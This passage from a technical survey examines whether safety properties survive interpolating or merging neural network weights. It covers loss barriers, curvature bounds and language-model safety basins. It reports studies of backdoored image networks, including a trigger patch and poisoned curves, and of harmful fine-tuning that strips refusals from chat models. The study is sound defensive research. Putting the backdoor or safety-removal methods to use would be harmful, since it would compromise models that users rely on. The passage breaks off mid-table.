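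Even when two networks differ in only one inner layer, safe endpoints do not guarantee that the networks between them are safe, because the later layers are nonlinear. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) interpolated single blocks of an image network from their random initial weights to their trained weights, keeping the rest of the network in its trained state. For some blocks the loss rose along the path, and it rose more in deeper networks. One endpoint of each path contained an untrained block, so the experiment does not show what happens between two fully trained models.

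### A bound from the curvature

When A and B differ in many layers, the scores are no longer linear in α, but they may still be close to linear. The second derivative of a score measures how sharply it bends. Let ℓ(α) be the straight line between the score's two endpoint values. If the second derivative with respect to α is never larger than K in size, then

|s(α) − ℓ(α)| ≤ (K/2) α(1 − α) ≤ K/8

The difference s(α) − ℓ(α) is 0 at both ends. Subtracting (K/2) α(1 − α) from it gives a function that is still 0 at both ends and has a second derivative of at least 0. This function is convex, so it cannot rise above 0 in between, which proves the upper limit. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower limit.

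For the pump at x = 1, the second derivative is −4.5 at every α, so K = 4.5 and the bound is 0.5625. The midpoint is off by exactly that much, which means that no better general bound in terms of K exists. To certify the pump's limit of 1.2 from the endpoints alone, a certifier would have to know that K is at most 1.6. (Interval bounds, which only use the fact that both weights stay between 0.5 and 2, would allow a factor as high as 4.)

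For a chat model, the useful quantity is the margin, the score of a safe reply minus the score of an unsafe one. If the margin exceeds K/8 at both endpoints, where K is now a bound for the margin, the safe reply scores higher along the whole path. This limits the attack success rate. Suppose an evaluator tests 500 harmful requests and, for 480 of them, some safe reply leads every unsafe one by more than K/8 in both models. If the model always picks the highest-scoring reply, no model on the path can comply with more than 20 of the 500.

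Testing models between the endpoints shrinks the bound quickly, but the bound can be calculated only if K is known. With n equal steps between tested models, the score can differ from the straight lines joining the measured values by at most K/(8n²). Testing five models on the pump's path, endpoints included, would reduce the bound from 0.5625 to about 0.035.

The bound also needs the second derivative to exist everywhere, and relu has a corner at 0. The alarm network's output for x = 1 is |1 − 2α|, which consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at α = 0.5, where it doesn't exist. Someone who overlooked that point would set K = 0 and wrongly conclude that the alarm works at every setting.

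A bound on the slope works even where the output has corners. If the output changes by at most S per unit of α, it can differ from the average of its endpoint values by at most S/2 plus half the difference between them. In the alarm network, S = 2 and the endpoint values are equal, so the output could fall by 1, and it does. Slope bounds are easier to justify but usually much looser, because they allow for a score that moves toward the limit at the maximum rate and reverses halfway.

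Zhao and colleagues give a related bound for the loss. They start from a curve of constant loss between the two models. If the curve bends only slightly, the straight line stays close to it, at a distance of at most roughly

κ d² / 8

where κ is the curve's greatest curvature and d is the distance between the models. Multiplying this distance by the steepest rate at which the loss can change gives a limit on the loss. For the pump, κ is about 0.71 and d about 2.12. The approximate formula gives 0.40 and the exact version 0.48, while the midpoint is really 0.35 from the curve. The argument tacitly assumes that the curve takes a fairly direct route, since a gently bending curve could also go the long way round a large circle.

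### Why K is hard to find for a deep network

The second derivative adds up a term for every pair of weights:

s″(α) = Σ δᵢ δⱼ · ∂²s/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Here δᵢ is weight i in B minus the same weight in A, and the last factor measures how the two weights interact. In the pump only one pair interacts, and it counts twice, once in each order, which gives 2 × (−1.5) × 1.5 = −4.5. A model with seven billion weights has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

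Running three nearby models and comparing their scores is enough to estimate the score's curvature at one α for one request. But K has to hold at every α and, for a certificate, for every request in the population. The score could curve most sharply at an untested α, so measured curvature gives only an estimate of K.

A proof has to use the structure of the network. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, describe this structure for networks with relu between their layers. For a given input, each hidden unit is either active, passing its value forward, or inactive, passing 0. The activation pattern is the list of active units. As long as the pattern stays the same, each relu either always copies its input or always outputs 0, so the network only multiplies and adds. The output is a sum over all the routes from an input to the output that pass only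 through active units. Each route contributes the input times one weight from every layer it crosses.

Along the path from A to B, each of those weights is a linear function of α. A route through L layers multiplies L such functions, so the output is a polynomial in α of degree at most L. The pump has two layers, and its output is quadratic in α. When A and B differ only in the last layer, the other factors are constant and the degree is 1.

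Endpoint tests suffice in the last-layer case because two values determine a straight line. A quadratic needs three values, and a polynomial of degree 50 needs 51. The output of a deeper network can therefore rise and fall more times between the endpoints, although it need not.

The same sum yields a guaranteed K, but usually a useless one. Take a network with 100 units in each hidden layer and a single input of size 1. Let no weight exceed 0.1 in size, and let no weight differ by more than 0.01 between A and B. The second derivative of one route's contribution has L(L − 1) terms, and each term contains two weight changes and L − 2 weights. With four layers there are a million routes, so K is at most

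10⁶ × 12 × 0.01² × 0.1² = 12

and the score can stray by at most 1.5. With eight layers, the same calculation gives K = 560,000 and a bound of 70,000. If the weights have mixed signs, as they do in practice, the actual output would typically be below 1, because positive and negative routes nearly cancel. The calculation adds up their sizes and ignores the cancelling. A better bound would have to show how much of it survives at every α.

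Even this loose K is guaranteed only if no unit switches on or off along the path. Alexandr and Montúfar describe how the space of weights divides into regions with different patterns of active units, each with its own polynomial. The output is continuous across the boundary between two regions, but it can have a corner there. In the alarm network, both hidden units switch at α = 0.5, where the output turns. A path through a large network may cross many such boundaries, at points that depend on the input.

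Most current language models use activation functions smoother than relu, which removes the corners but can leave sharp bends. They also contain operations that are not polynomials, such as the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. The models' own scores therefore have no fixed degree in α, and no fixed number of tests would determine them.

### Why practice often looks better

Developers merge models every day and often get good ones, even though the error can be unbounded. Zhao and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which they do not prove, is that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches only a small part of all the weight settings with minimal loss. They prove that bad pairs exist, but developers merge pairs that training has produced. In support of their explanation, they cite earlier work in which other training methods found less well-connected solutions.

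Shared ancestry probably matters more for the hospital's merge. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a straight line of low loss between two networks typically requires that they shared the early part of their training or that their units have been aligned. The chat model and its medical fine-tune meet the first condition, and their weights are also close together.

It helps a good deal if A and B are close, because the formula for s″ multiplies two weight changes. If the differences between A and B are half as large and the network's curvature is similar, K falls to a quarter. In the pump, if A is (1.1, 0.909) and B is (0.909, 1.1), the worst overdose is only 0.9%, so the dose stays well below the limit of 1.2.

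An early experiment with language models fits this account. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large once on negative film reviews (A) and once on positive ones (B). Between A and B, the perplexity of the generated text stayed stable, and the text became steadily more positive as α rose. The probabilities of favourable words after "The movie was" also rose steadily, while those of unfavourable words fell.

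They also added the difference between the two fine-tunes to the base model, once in the weights and once in the scores. The resulting curves for sentiment and perplexity almost coincided, as they would if the scores were nearly linear in the weights. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the short distance the weights moved during fine-tuning. By contrast, Kiss and colleagues studied networks that had been trained separately and aligned only afterwards, and found that near A, mixing weights moved the scores in a clearly different direction from mixing scores.

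If the near-linearity holds for a given pair, the last-layer reasoning applies approximately, including its caveat about third answers. The film-review experiment used a 2019 model and measured sentiment, grammar and fluency. Refusal behavior could be much less linear, even over a short distance, because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise developers to check whether the solutions their training method finds are approximately connected before averaging them.

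## Checking whether two models are connected by a low-loss line

The usual check before averaging two models is to measure the loss at several points on the line between their weights. If the loss hardly rises, the models are linearly mode connected. The check takes little compute and catches merges that break the network, such as the alarm merge in which swapped units cancelled out. A flat loss curve is much weaker evidence that a merge is safe than that it works, because models with the same loss can differ in how well they withstand attacks and what they base their answers on.

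### How to measure a loss barrier

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define the loss barrier as

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½ [L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where L is the average loss on a chosen dataset and the maximum runs over all α from 0 to 1. They take the definition from work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020. In practice, an evaluator would go through these steps:

1. Choose data that neither model has trained on, and decide in advance how large a barrier counts as small.
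2. Choose evenly spaced values of α, including 0 and 1. Kiss and colleagues used 25 values on each line.
3. Build the model at each α and recompute any stored normalisation statistics.
4. Measure the loss and the accuracy of every model on the same examples.
5. Subtract the average endpoint loss from the highest loss, then test more values of α around the peak.

If there is time to test only one point, the midpoint is the best choice because the loss usually peaks near it. A high loss there shows that the line between the models is not low-loss, but a low loss doesn't rule out a peak elsewhere.

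A coarse grid can miss the peak, which makes the barrier look too small. Noise makes it look too large, because the highest of 25 noisy losses is high partly by chance. Kiss and colleagues show how strong such a selection effect can be, though for the best model on a line rather than the worst. Moving a fixed step from A towards an unaligned B lowered accuracy by 0.073 percentage points on average. When they picked the best α for each pair using the test data, accuracy on the same lines appeared to rise by 0.056 points. A cautious evaluator therefore finds the peak on one half of the data and measures its height on the other half.

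Unequal endpoints cause a different problem. Suppose that on medical text the chat model A has a loss of 2.0, the medical model B has 1.0, and the midpoint has 1.9, with no higher loss anywhere than A's own. The formula gives a barrier of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. It would give 0.5 even if the loss fell in a perfectly straight line from A to B, because the result can never be less than half the difference between the endpoints. Other papers compare the path with something else:

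| What the path's loss is compared with | Largest excess in the example |
|---|---|
| The average of the endpoint losses | 0.5 |
| The straight line between the endpoint losses | 0.4 |
| The worse endpoint loss | 0 |

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) compares the loss along the path with a straight line between the two endpoint losses. This comparison suits the hospital's merge best, because it shows that the midpoint has gained almost none of B's medical skill. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss with that of the worse endpoint, and by that measure the same merge would have no barrier. Readers therefore need to know which comparison was used when a report claims that two models are connected.

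There is no agreed threshold for a small barrier. Kiss and colleagues ask for a value near zero, while Yang and colleagues allow "a small tolerance threshold" but don't specify a number in their definition. One sensible option is to compare the barrier with the difference in loss between two training runs of the same recipe. Even a tiny barrier can hide large increases in loss because it is an average. An average rise of 0.01 over 10,000 examples could come from a rise of 10 on just ten examples, which might be the harmful requests.

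Lower loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image classifiers on different, deliberately unbalanced parts of a dataset and merged them. The merged model had a lower test loss than either parent, but it wasn't more accurate than both.

### Normalisation statistics

Some image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each unit's activity during training and use them to rescale that activity. After a merge, the stored values no longer match the network's actual activity. Suppose a unit's activity has variance 1 in both A and B, and the two activities are uncorrelated. In the midpoint model, the unit outputs roughly their average, which has variance ½, but the stored variance is still 1. The rescaled activity therefore has a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1. If ten layers each shrank the signal this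 much, only about 3% of it would remain.

Ainsworth and colleagues recommend recomputing the statistics on real data after merging. Otherwise an evaluator may attribute a barrier to the weights when the stored statistics cause it. Recomputing matters for certification because the finished model then depends on the data used for the new statistics as well as on A, B and α. A slider would need new statistics for every position.

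Layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input, did not cause this problem in their experiments. Most language models use layer normalisation or a close variant, so the problem mainly affects image models.

### When the line is low

In 2018, two groups, one led by Garipov and the other by Draxler, showed that simple curves of nearly constant loss connect independently trained networks. But a straight path of low loss usually requires the networks to share the start of their training, as the hospital's two models do. Two copies of a partly trained network also meet this condition, even if a developer trains them further on differently ordered data.

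Lubana and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues in which a pretrained model and its fine-tune stayed linearly connected on the original pretraining data. This tendency has known exceptions. Ainsworth and colleagues cite 2022 work by Juneja and colleagues in which linear connectivity sometimes failed even after fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues also produced barriers by fine-tuning with a large learning rate, which made each training step change the weights a lot.

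Networks with separate beginnings usually have a high barrier between them. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of it comes from the order of the hidden units, so that a suitable reordering of B would leave almost no barrier between B and A. Trying every order is out of the question. A small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 of them. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore developed three methods to find a good one:

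- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. It improves one layer's order at a time while holding the others fixed, until nothing changes.
- The third method searches for the order that gives the midpoint model the lowest loss. It works best but is by far the slowest.

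Weight matching took 33 seconds for ResNet50, a standard image network, and did almost as well as the slowest of the three methods. All three methods reduced the loss barrier to zero on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching also removed the barrier between two very wide ResNet20 networks. They were the first independently trained ResNets with no measurable barrier between them.

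Matching doesn't always remove the barrier. It left one between ResNet20 models of standard width, and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it reduced the barrier by only 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also report failures early in training, with unsuitable learning rates, and for ConvNeXt, an image architecture with few interchangeable units. They suspect there are other failures not yet found. Even when the search fails, a good order may exist.

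Reordering can also fail to produce a low-loss line. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two tiny networks that correctly identify all points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while the other does the reverse. Without reordering, all the weights that carry the input cancel at the midpoint, and the merged network outputs "no" for every point. None of the four possible orders gives a low-loss line, because the two networks perform the same checks in different layers. The paper argues that ordinary training tends to avoid such pairs, though it does not explain why.

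Later work has relaxed some of these limits. According to Kiss and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues extended the results in 2022 to networks with and without batch normalisation. In 2025, Theus and colleagues used a broader class of symmetries to connect separately trained transformers for the first time. Alignment is rarely necessary for merging language models with a common base. It matters when the two models were pretrained separately, and the aligned pair then needs its own barrier measurement.

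### A small peak near each end

Even after a successful alignment, accuracy can have two peaks along the line. The small gain that Kiss and colleagues found near A, at α = 0.1, also appears near B, at α = 0.9, and accuracy falls from each peak towards the midpoint. Over 50 aligned pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at sixteen times the standard width, the gain averaged 0.181 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.137, so some individual models will show no gain.

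The accuracy peak depended on both width and alignment. It was 0.118 points at eight times the standard width, 0.053 at four times, and negligible at one or two times. Moving the same distance in a random direction lowered accuracy by only 0.002 points, so the gain came from moving towards another trained network. When Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of the weights before aligning the networks, average accuracy dropped from about 94.5% to 74.6%, but the peak grew to 1.54 points. They also found similar peaks in the plots of earlier papers, though nobody had discussed them.

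A gain of 0.18 points hardly matters to a user, but it matters to a certifier because it can lead to a wrong extrapolation. Accuracy on these lines rises, falls, rises and falls again, so someone who tested only α = 0 and α = 0.1 would see an improvement and might expect it to continue just before accuracy falls. The loss barrier doesn't show this pattern because it records only the highest point of the loss.

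### Robust models with weaker ones between them

Image classifiers are a clear test case for whether a flat loss preserves a safety property. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by creating such images at every training step and teaching the network to classify them correctly.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, who are a different group from the one behind the rescaling theorem, independently trained pairs of VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They joined each pair by a curve:

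θ(α) = (1 − α)² θ_A + 2α(1 − α) θ_C + α² θ_B

θ_C is the weights of a third network, trained to make the average loss along the curve low. At the midpoint, each weight is half the third network's value plus a quarter of each endpoint's. Training used the full training set and the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

They then attacked nine models on each curve, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, using the whole test set. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and refined each image over ten rounds. The loss on the attacked images is the robustness loss, and higher values mean a more vulnerable model.

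For all three kinds of pair (two ordinary networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and two adversarially trained), the curve between the endpoints had no barrier in ordinary loss but did have one in robustness loss. This barrier was more pronounced when at least one endpoint was adversarially trained. When both were, the models between them were less robust than either endpoint. A certifier who tested robustness only at the endpoints and ordinary loss in between would have wrongly certified the whole curve.

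The hill doesn't appear in the ordinary loss because that loss depends only on each unaltered image, while robustness depends on how steeply the loss rises around it. Zhao and colleagues found that the robustness loss rose and fell with the sharpest curvature of the loss around the test images. Their proof of this link fails because one step requires the ordinary loss to stay constant along the path for all nearby images too. The robustness loss would then also be constant, and there would be no hill. The correlation is best treated as an empirical result.

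It is less clear how much this applies to merging. The path was a trained curve, and its third network was not trained on attacked images, so a loss of robustness in the middle is hardly surprising. When Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on attacked images, the hill between two robust networks disappeared, but the hill between an ordinary and a robust network remained. The experiment shows that a path can have flat loss and safe endpoints and still contain less safe models, but not how often this happens on the straight line between two fine-tunes of one base.

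### Compromised models with clean ones between them

The same paper also reports a contrasting result. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave whenever a trigger is present. They did this by adding a small white block to 10% of the training images and relabelling those images as one class. Both networks then handled ordinary images fairly well, with error rates of 15% and 13%, but the trigger worked 99.9% of the time in one and 98% in the other.

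They joined the two with a curve of the same form, this time training the third network on a small number of clean images. With 2,500 clean images, the trigger worked 1.1% of the time at α = 0.1, and accuracy was 88%. Most models between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 resisted the backdoor. With 50 clean images, the trigger worked 2.5% of the time at α = 0.1, but accuracy fell to 63%.

This also differed from plain merging because at α = 0.1 the third network, which was trained only on clean images, already contributes 18% of each weight. Fine-tuning a compromised network on the same 2,500 images reduced the trigger's success to 1.5%, with 84% accuracy. Clean data is only part of the explanation, though, because on a dataset of house numbers with 250 clean images, fine-tuning left the trigger working 63% of the time, against 4.3% for a model on the curve. Adding random noise to the weights ruined accuracy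 on both datasets, yet the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 42% to 51% of the time on the house numbers.

Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects this defence. The attacker trained both endpoints and the curve between them on poisoned images until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time at every point on the curve, then released the endpoints. A defender who trained a new curve between those endpoints on clean data still got mostly repaired models between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. The same endpoints were therefore connected by both a compromised path and a largely clean one, so testing only the endpoints could not have distinguished the two paths.

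A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the repair worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a user choose a model whose clean accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the endpoint's, as a sign that it has moved far enough away. Here a moderate loss of accuracy was a better sign than a flat curve, because the flattest part of the curve was near the backdoored endpoints.

### The same loss from different cues

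Two models can also reach the same loss by different means. Suppose a filter for harmful requests has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it contains a flagged word and −1 if not. In the available data the two always agree. Filter A uses only x₁, filter B uses only x₂, and the merge computes

(1 − α) x₁ + α x₂

and blocks the request if the result is positive. Every merge is perfect on this data, so there is no barrier. For a harmful request without a flagged word the result is 1 − 2α, and every merge with α of 0.5 or more lets it through. A test with such requests would have exposed B at once, whereas the loss curve gives no hint of the problem.

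Lubana and colleagues studied this situation in trained networks. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position depended on the correct class, so that a network could learn to classify an image from the box alone. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture behind it, leave both unaffected.

A network that used the box and one that used the picture were easy to connect by a trained curve with low loss, but the straight line between them had a loss barrier, even after reordering the units. Models along the curve still differed in which cue they used. Lubana and colleagues therefore conjectured that two models without a linear connection must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger networks. Juneja and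 colleagues found a similar pattern in text classifiers at about the same time.

The converse of the conjecture is false, as the filter example shows, and Lubana and colleagues do not claim it. If their conjecture is right, a barrier between the chat model and the medical model would suggest that the two rely on different cues, which would be a good reason to stop. Without a barrier, they could still rely on different cues.

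Their fine-tuning experiments make this more troubling. They trained networks on data in which 90% of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. After fine-tuning with small steps, accuracy was 64.7% on images without a box, 97.9% with the box in its usual place, and 15.3% with the box in a random place. When the box stayed in place but the rest of the image was replaced, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 90.7% of the time. In related runs, small or medium steps left the fine-tuned network linearly connected to the original and still dependent on the box.

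To remove the habit, Lubana and colleagues added one term to the training loss that pushes the network to weights separated from the original's by a loss barrier, and another that makes it treat images with and without the box alike. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 68.1%, and the network followed the box on replaced pictures only 13.1% of the time, close to chance. If safety training works like gentle fine-tuning, a low-loss line between a base model and its safety-trained version may partly mean that the safety-trained version still has the base model's habits. This is an inference from image networks with an artificial cue, and language models may well behave differently.

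### Does a shared checkpoint guarantee the path?

Yang and colleagues argue that a shared pretrained model is enough to make every merge valid. They interpolate between an instruction-tuned model A, which answers directly, and a reasoning model B from the same family, which writes a long chain of thought first. Their system chooses α for each question, with higher values for harder ones. One version can choose any α from 0 to 1, so certifying its safety would require the path claim. Another version chooses from a set of candidate values and requires only a list claim. In both, the wording of a request affects which model answers it.

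Their proposition states that for every α from 0 to 1,

L(θ(α)) ≤ max{L(θ_A), L(θ_B)} + ε

In words, the task loss on the path never exceeds that of the worse endpoint by more than ε. The proof starts from the shared checkpoint and cites Neyshabur and colleagues for a theorem that all fine-tunes of one pretrained model stay in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. It then concludes that the straight line also stays in the basin, "assuming" that the basin is approximately convex nearby.

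The argument depends on that assumption, which is also what the proof set out to show, since a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Connectedness alone isn't enough. The pump's two correct settings lay on a connected curve of correct settings, but the straight line between them still led to overdoses. The premise about fine-tunes is also doubtful as a general rule, since Lubana and colleagues found barriers between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version. Because ε has no stated value, the inequality holds for any pair of models if ε is large enough.

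As further support, Yang and colleagues report that the weights of the two models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This shows that the models are similar overall, but not that a low-loss line connects them. If B were identical to A except that weights making up 0.5% of A's squared length had the opposite sign, the similarity would still be 0.99. In a model with four billion weights of equal magnitude, that would be 20 million weights, and all of them would be 0 at the midpoint of the line.

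The measurements are better evidence than the proof. For a pair of Qwen3 models with four billion weights, Yang and colleagues report these averages over five mathematics tests:

| α | Accuracy | Replies counted as thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruction-tuned) | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 (reasoning) | 88.2% | 100% |

Accuracy holds up along the path, and the merge at α = 0.7 scores higher than both parents. The style of reply changes much more abruptly, from never including thinking at α = 0.3 to always including it at α = 0.7. In a second pair, with seven billion weights, the merge at α = 0.5 scored 20% on a set of competition problems, the same as the instruction-tuned model, but wrote about ten times as much text. If a harmless behavior can appear this abruptly while accuracy rises steadily, refusals could disappear in the same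 way.

Yang and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as α rises, under two further assumptions. First, B must be at least as likely as A to answer each question correctly. Second, if the merged model's success rate departs from the straight line between its parents' rates, the departure must change with α at a rate smaller than the average gap between the parents. The second assumption rarely holds for refusals when both endpoints are safe, which is the case a certifier needs. Two safe endpoints refuse harmful requests about equally often, so the gap is close to zero and almost any departure from the straight line violates the assumption.

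Replacing the task loss in the proposition with a safety loss would not fix it either. The cited findings about fine-tunes concern the loss on ordinary tasks, and in the experiments with robust classifiers, one loss stayed flat along a path while another rose and then fell. But the barrier formula works for any quantity that can be measured at each α, so an evaluator can use the attack success rate instead of the loss. Because the certificate sets an absolute limit, the evaluator can compare the highest rate on the path with that limit instead of the endpoints' average.

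## How measured safety changes between real language models

Measuring the attack success rate along a path gives more direct evidence about safety than measuring the loss. Several groups have made this or a similar measurement on real language models, but mostly on paths with one unsafe endpoint. On some of these paths, safety holds for a while and then drops abruptly. In one sweep, most of the safety gain was gone after the first tenth of the path. There is less evidence about paths between two parents that both pass their safety tests, which is the case a supplier would most like to certify.

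### A flat region with a steep edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how often a model complies with harmful requests as its weights move along a path. One path was the straight line from Llama 2 7B, a base model without safety training, to its chat version. They divided each path into 20 steps and sent each resulting model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals.

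The chat model complied with harmful requests far less often than the base model, and models close to it on the line between the two were just as safe. Peng and colleagues found the safety of these nearby models surprising because earlier work had shown how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training, which suggested that small changes to the chat model's weights in any direction might make it less safe.

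They then moved four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) in random directions and measured the attack success rate S of

θ + r d

where d is random noise, scaled so that in each layer it is as long as the list of the layer's own weights. At r = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as long as the weights. All four models stayed about as safe as the original up to some distance, and then the attack success rate rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. It also appeared when they replaced the phrase list with LlamaGuard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and when they used a different set of harmful requests. The basin was wider for the Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights than for the one with seven billion.

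Capability changed differently from safety. Along one random direction, the Llama 2 chat model's scores on three subjects from a standard multiple-choice exam changed gradually, and its algebra score was as high at r = 0.2 as anywhere. At r = −0.25, the model correctly added up a company's spending over two years but also began to explain how to create and spread computer viruses, so an evaluator who used general competence as a warning sign would have missed the safety failure. At r = 0.25, it refused the virus request but said that the spending question was unclear.

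The phrase list misclassified responses in both directions. When Peng and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's prompt format, it often repeated the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. These instructions contain phrases from the list, so the repetition counted as a refusal and the base model looked safer than it was. At r = ±0.5, the model wrote gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase and so counted as compliance. The gibberish doesn't explain the step, since the text remained fluent up to about r = 0.4 and some fluent models already complied.

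With 80 requests, the measured rate can only change in increments of 1.25 percentage points, and the requests are the first 80 entries of a list, not a random sample. The 20 steps could also miss a narrow peak. The larger limitation for merging is that only one end of the line from Llama 2 to its chat version is safe, so the line cannot show whether safety holds between two safe models.

The basin also depends on which prompts the evaluator uses. Of six published attack prompts that were supposed to work on the Llama 2 chat model, four did, but they were much less effective on some slightly altered versions of the model. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by tuning prompts on several neighbouring models at once. A merge may therefore look more robust than it is if an evaluator tests it only with attacks developed on its parents.

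### VISAGE measures depth more than width

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in one number, VISAGE. It averages the safety margin, 100 minus the attack success rate in percent, over models with r between −0.5 and 0.5:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S), over models with S < 100

They average the result over three random directions, after finding that more directions changed it little. Higher scores are better.

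| Chat model | Attack success rate, 520 requests | VISAGE | VISAGE without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.40 | 81.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 73.56 |

Llama 3 scored 90.40 with Llama 2's system prompt, since it has none of its own. The paper gives a second value for Vicuna, 73.26. The system prompt can matter more than the choice of model. An earlier Mistral version scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 without one.

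The condition S < 100 leaves out every point where the model complies with all the requests, so the score is hard to interpret as a safe distance. Suppose one model refuses every request up to r = 0.1 on either side and another up to r = 0.4, and both comply with every request beyond those distances. Taken literally, the definition gives both a perfect 100. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and propose width as a separate measure for future work.

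"Navigating the Safety Landscape" also suggests that VISAGE predicts how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of the 520 requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The models rank in the order their VISAGE scores predict, but the differences are small, and two models are too few to establish a relationship. In both models, ten examples removed most of the safety that had remained when the weights were moved in random directions.

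### Much narrower in some directions

The fine-tuning result shows why a wide basin in random directions gives little assurance that a merged model is safe. Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, and a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to all of them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, a different group from the one that studied instruction-tuned and reasoning models, compared two specific directions. The alignment direction is the difference between a safety-trained model and its base model. The harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful data makes to the weights. For each direction they report the largest perturbation at which the model still counts as safe:

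| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin. The measure could overstate the safe range, because some distances shorter than the largest safe one may be unsafe.

Their table supports a claim only about the harmful direction, not their broader conclusion that any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly makes a model unsafe. The harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but so are their random directions, at 0.0085. Peng and colleagues had moved chat models a long way in random directions before safety failed, so being perpendicular to the alignment direction is not enough to make a direction dangerous.

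In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights and report a cosine similarity with the original above 0.99987 in every layer. This limits the sideways movement to about 1.6% of the length of a layer's weights. Each of Peng and colleagues' steps is about 5%, so by this rough comparison their random curves are too coarse to show how safety changes at the scale of such a fine-tune. If the distances in *AsFT* use the same relative scale, a movement of 1.6% along the harmful direction would leave the basin in all three models, while the same movement along the alignment direction would use at most an eighth of the tolerance.

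The hospital supplier's medical fine-tune doesn't move the weights exactly in either of these directions. Safety along its direction could be nearly as robust as along a random one or nearly as fragile as along the harmful one. The supplier can't tell which from the width of the basin around the chat model, so it has to measure safety along the line it will use.

### A sweep from base model to instruction-tuned model

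Developers sometimes deliberately merge a safety-trained model back towards its base. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to reduce overconfidence, which instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions, here including its safety training) makes much worse. On graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of their Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% before instruction tuning to over 90% afterwards, with little change in accuracy. Merging with the base model reversed part of this increase and often produced a model more accurate than either of the originals.

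The safety tests used two pairs of models, one from Gemma-3-12B and one from Qwen-2.5-7B. In each pair, A is the base model and B is the instruction-tuned one, and the interpolation weight α runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. ToxiGen is a test about hateful language, and a higher score is safer. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, and a lower score is safer because it indicates less hazardous knowledge.

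| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
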